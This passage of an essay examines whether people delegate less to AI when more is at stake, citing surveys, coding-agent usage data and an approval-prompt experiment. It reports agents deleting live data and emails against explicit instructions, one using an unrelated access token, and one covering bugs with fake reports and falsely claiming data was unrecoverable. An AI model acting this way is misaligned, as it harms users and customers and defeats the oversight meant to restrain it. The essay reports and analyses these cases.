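| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

The top and bottom of the table fit the idea that people are less willing to delegate when they have more to lose. People wanted AI to do much less for their mental health than for their travel plans, and 31.8% wanted it to do nothing for their mental health, compared with 10.4% for travel.

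The middle of the table fits less well. Personal finance scored almost exactly the average for all nine areas, and about the same as household tasks such as adjusting the heating. In finance, 17.0% wanted AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing, compared with 15.0% and 16.0% across the whole survey. So people weren't especially reluctant to let AI handle their money. Creative work scored slightly below physical health, though a bad illustration rarely hurts anyone. The worry that AI would make life less fulfilling probably explains that result better than risk does, since people who had that worry wanted less automation.

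Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much each task affected the respondent's own long-term well-being or identity. The answers didn't predict how much automation people wanted. With trust in the AI and other factors held constant, people who gave the highest answer scored only about 0.05 points higher on desired automation than those who gave the lowest, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.20. Answers to a similar question about the well-being of people the respondent cared about didn't significantly predict desired automation either.

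However, controlling for trust could hide the effect of serious stakes if they discourage delegation by lowering trust. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI was 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health, and each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more automation. Trust could therefore account for about 0.4 of the 0.9-point gap in automation between the two areas. If people distrust AI with their mental health because a mistake there would be serious, the stakes are discouraging delegation, even though this appears as an effect of trust.

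People who wanted AI to do at least a little of a task also described how it should work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, 48.0% asked the AI to do the task itself, and many asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to keep the final say, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for a right to review, approve or override. More people might have asked for this right if the question had mentioned oversight.

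### How closely people watch coding agents

People answering a survey lose nothing if an imaginary agent fails. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%.

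Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible because someone who approves every command seldom needs to interrupt.

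But interruptions are a poor measure of how well people guard against disasters. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who often interrupts for these reasons can still miss a command that deletes a database.

It's also unclear how much any one user relaxes over time. People who dislike working with an agent may quit long before their 750th session, leaving the enthusiasts. Some new users may not have found the auto-approval setting yet. Relaxing may also be reasonable if the agent is improving. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

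Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users started 25% of interactive sessions with approval prompts switched off, and approved 97% of the prompts that did appear. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a harmful command. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Boredom or a growing belief that the agent was safe could explain the decline.

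The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. The experiment shows how badly people supervise an agent when little is at stake for them, as the low-stakes claim predicts. People might read more carefully if the command would delete their own work. Making the same swap in people's own projects, without running the command, would test the willingness brake much better.

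*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined a setting closer to everyday work, using more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), as reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Improvements in the agents' code could also explain these changes.

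Auto-approval has also become a worse measure of over-delegation. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. A separate AI classifier now checks each action in this mode and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the testers' experiment. A user who switches from reading prompts to auto mode gives the agent more freedom but may also get better checking. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in such results, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

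### Whether autonomy falls as risk rises

Anthropic's February study also covered agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Claude rated 998,481 of their actions for risk and autonomy, each on a scale of 1 to 10, and Anthropic grouped similar actions together. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic describes that part of its chart as "sparsely populated but not empty".

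The small overlap between risky and highly autonomous groups doesn't by itself show that risk limits autonomy, because the overlap could be small even if the two were unrelated. For example, if 5% of groups were risky and 20% were highly autonomous, only 1% would be both by chance. Evidence that risk limits autonomy would have to show a smaller overlap than chance would produce.

The evidence from individual groups is mixed. Agents retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and only 3.2 for autonomy, as expected if people delegate less when they have something at stake. But agents trading cryptocurrency for profit were among the most autonomous, at 7.7, with a risk score of only 2.2. If those trades used the operators' own money, the operators were giving software a lot of freedom to spend it. Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone had executed the trades, so some may have been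 simulations.

The best evidence that people hold back is that only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The share may also be low because most software work is easy to undo, whoever supervises it. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved. The true shares are probably lower, because Anthropic found that Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none.

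People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complexity isn't the same as risk, but this drop makes it less likely that people simply supervise more when more can go wrong. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In the economic model, the added effort of checking can outweigh a larger possible loss.

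A comparison of manual approval with auto mode is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is safer. But people wary of losing data might choose manual approval for their most dangerous work, which could explain part of the gap even if the approvals reduced harm.

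None of these figures shows who would have borne the loss. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7 out of 10 on Anthropic's severity scale whether the database belongs to the user, an employer or a client. The same deletion may take up only an afternoon for a programmer at a large company but put the owner of a small one out of business. Researchers could learn more by comparing the settings the same person uses for a hobby project, an employer's code and a client's code, provided that losing any of them would do similar damage.

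### Agents that deleted their users' data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood and spent more than $600 on top of his subscription in three and a half days. On July 18, he complained that it had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The agent then deleted his live database.

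The agent had permission to change that database because Replit didn't yet automatically separate test data from live data. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, by his count, told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do what it did. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent wiped records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent's messages wrongly stated that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it himself. Neither report mentions harm to customers.

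Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email. Yue asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

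Yue called this a "rookie mistake". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that the real inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial. Weeks without an error on a small inbox are weak evidence about a large one, but even Yue, whose job is AI safety, relied on them. The loss was Yue's own, and the reports describe no harm to anyone else.

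The third case, in April 2026, hurt other people too. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Crane describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem with login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the live data that PocketOS kept with its hosting provider, Railway.

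Crane had set rules against destructive commands and believed the token could only add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but that its process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious.

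The only backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. The rental firms still had a day or more of disruption that they could have done nothing to prevent.

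All three people tried to restrain the agent, but mainly with instructions it could fail to follow, and they left it technically able to do the damage. Yue could have tried it on a copy of the inbox, and Crane could have used a narrower token. Lemkin had fewer options because he found no way to enforce a freeze in Replit, so he would have had to keep the agent away from live data altogether. These cases count against the idea that people don't care about risks to their own data, but they also show that prompt instructions alone do little to protect it.

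Crane made a kind of mistake that wasn't part of the economic model. The delegators in that model could misjudge how often the AI fails, but they knew how much harm an error would do. Crane thought the agent was working in a test environment, where an error would do little harm, and didn't know that it could reach the live data. A person can be very cautious about high-stakes delegation and still delegate a high-stakes task without realizing it.

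Indifference to customers would be a poor explanation for what happened at PocketOS. Suppose that checking what the token could do would cost $50 of someone's time, and that losing the database would cost the company $100,000 and its customers another $100,000. The company should check if the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 2,000 when it counts only its own loss, or above 1 in 4,000 when it counts everyone's. Indifference changes the decision only if the chance is between those two figures, whereas someone who believes that the token controls only web domains won't check whether or not they care about customers.

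Stepping in when something went wrong wouldn't have saved the data either. Nobody can read a command, understand it and stop it in nine seconds unless they are already watching. Yue was watching, but was in the wrong room to intervene. Intervention works for slow or reversible mistakes, but protection against fast, irreversible ones has to be in place before the agent starts.

Other people have lost files when they didn't think much was at stake. Vanlightly describes Anurag Gupta, who was just playing around with Google's Gemini command-line agent when it deleted his files. Crane also mentions a Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles and lost a dissertation and other personal data. The risk to their own files may not have made these users less willing to delegate, because moving or sorting files doesn't feel dangerous.

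### Health advice and savings

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had asked AI about their own health in the past year. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), based on a survey with Gallup, found that one in four had ever used AI for health information or advice. More than half of the recent users in that survey used it to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor, and most still preferred a human for sensitive conversations.

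About eight in ten US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, compared with about three in ten from AI, according to PBS. Reluctance to trust AI with their health could explain the gap, but so could habit, or the fact that a chatbot can't examine a patient or prescribe most drugs.

Asking a chatbot about a symptom isn't over-delegation in itself. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that there is little direct evidence of how often people act on the answers without checking them. A later KFF poll found that most people who use AI or social media for health information are confident that they can tell what is true. KFF suggests this confidence may be why few of them verify the information.

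However, the poll's figures on checking are for social media. Among adults who get health information from social media, only 36% usually check it with a doctor, and 35% with another online source. People may check chatbots less because a chatbot answers their exact question and sounds like an expert, or they may check more because they have heard that AI makes things up. Until someone measures what AI users do after reading an answer, the social media figures are a rough guide at best.

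If AI users check as little as that, bearing the loss hasn't made them careful. Someone who dismisses a serious symptom on a chatbot's advice will suffer most of the harm. But a person who is confident of spotting bad advice sees little reason to look for it, even when their own health is at stake.

Some people also have no affordable way to check. Among people who used AI for health information, 19% told KFF that a major reason was being unable to afford a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider. Suppose a doctor's visit costs $200 and a chatbot has a 3% chance of wrongly reassuring someone about a symptom, causing $5,000 worth of harm to their health. The visit would prevent an expected loss of $150, which is less than its price, so skipping it is sensible, though a bad outcome could still be terrible. Someone who could phone a nurse, using $20 worth of time, would be over-delegating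 if they didn't call.

There is even less evidence about savings. Nobody seems to have published good data on how often people move their own money on a chatbot's advice without checking it. Wheeler and colleagues measured what people would want an AI to do, and the savings experiment at the London School of Economics used imaginary money, so neither shows what people do when a mistake would cost them their own savings.

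It is also hard to say how much of a financial loss the user would bear. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as "murky" when an AI agent makes a bad purchase. Someone who expects the bank to refund a mistaken $500 order has less reason to check it than someone who expects to pay. If the bank refuses, the first person will have taken a large risk with their own money while believing the risk was mostly the bank's.

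### People who never hand the task over

Incidents can't show how often reluctance stops people from delegating. Suppose 1,000 business owners consider giving an agent access to their live data and 900 refuse. If 2% of the other 100 lose their data, there will be two incidents. There would also be two if only 100 owners had considered it and all had agreed. Reluctance would have kept 900 owners from taking the risk in the first case and none in the second, but the news reports would look the same.

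Many people may refuse to delegate. In a third of the answers to Wheeler and colleagues' main question, people wanted AI to do little or none of the task. Claude Code users with 750 sessions like the product enough to keep using it, but most of their sessions didn't use full auto-approval, and many of them still wanted to approve at least some actions.

How long people leave agents alone also suggests that users' willingness to delegate limits agents' autonomy. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases. If capability had been the only limit, each release should have produced a jump. Users seem to have been giving the agent less freedom than it could handle, but quickly giving it more.

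That is good evidence that people held back somewhat, but not necessarily because of risk. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, perhaps because most people had small tasks. Others may not have known what the agent could do or may have enjoyed writing the code themselves. Anthropic also suggests that people were giving the agent more ambitious tasks, which would lengthen turns even if their attitude to risk stayed the same.

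Someone reluctant to delegate may not be the one who decides, either. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. This may have made them safer, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught. But when an employer or software company sets the default, reluctant users limit the AI's autonomy only if they are allowed to change the setting and do so.

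### Three readings of the evidence

People do respond to what they stand to lose, even if they respond too little. They want less AI involvement in mental health than in travel, and Lemkin, Yue and Crane told their agents to hold back. In the experiment with puzzle-solvers, money and feedback led participants to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers. These findings are hard to explain if people hand over as much as the software allows, although that explanation does fit the Claude Code users who switch off prompts and the drivers who died in their own cars after they stopped watching the road.

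More plausibly, having something at stake does make people cautious about delegating, but less so as the AI comes to seem safer. That fits the rise in auto-approval with experience, Yue's move from a test inbox to a real one, and Altman's decision to abandon his security rule after two hours. If so, people will be least cautious with very reliable systems. This leads to over-delegation only when perceived risk falls faster than actual risk, as it did for Yue, or when the AI gains access to something more valuable without the user noticing, as it did at PocketOS.

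Lemkin's case fits this reading less well. Shortly before the agent deleted his database, he had seen it produce fake data and fake reports, so it had no clean record to reassure him. He also resumed using it on July 19, the day he learned his data could be recovered. Perhaps getting the data back made the risk seem smaller again, or perhaps he was enjoying himself too much to stop.

Another possibility is that people are cautious about whether to delegate but not about how closely to supervise. The students who turned down a better algorithm for serious services such as reading brain scans were cautious in this way. So are people who keep seeing a doctor but don't check what a chatbot tells them. Claude Code users seem to show the same pattern, because they reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions.

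The gap between those two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. A plan contains many steps, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a plan had 16 steps and users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans without being any more careful about plans than about commands. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

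Supervision does respond to the stakes at least somewhat, as the puzzle-solvers showed, but it is probably harder to sustain. Someone decides once whether to connect an agent to their email, and can give that decision their full attention. Supervising the agent may take hundreds of small decisions, nearly all of which turn out not to matter. A person could therefore decide carefully whether to connect the agent and still supervise it badly, even if they care equally about both.

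Users' fading caution therefore explains the most, and the difficulty of sustained supervision explains much of the rest. Observing how users behave after an agent destroys something of theirs would help separate these explanations. If their caution depends on perceived risk, they should return to manual approval and refuse more commands, at least for a while. If they are careful only about what to delegate, they should take the agent off the task that went wrong and supervise its other work as loosely as before. Companies like Anthropic could look for both patterns in their usage data, preferably separating users who got their files back from those who didn't.
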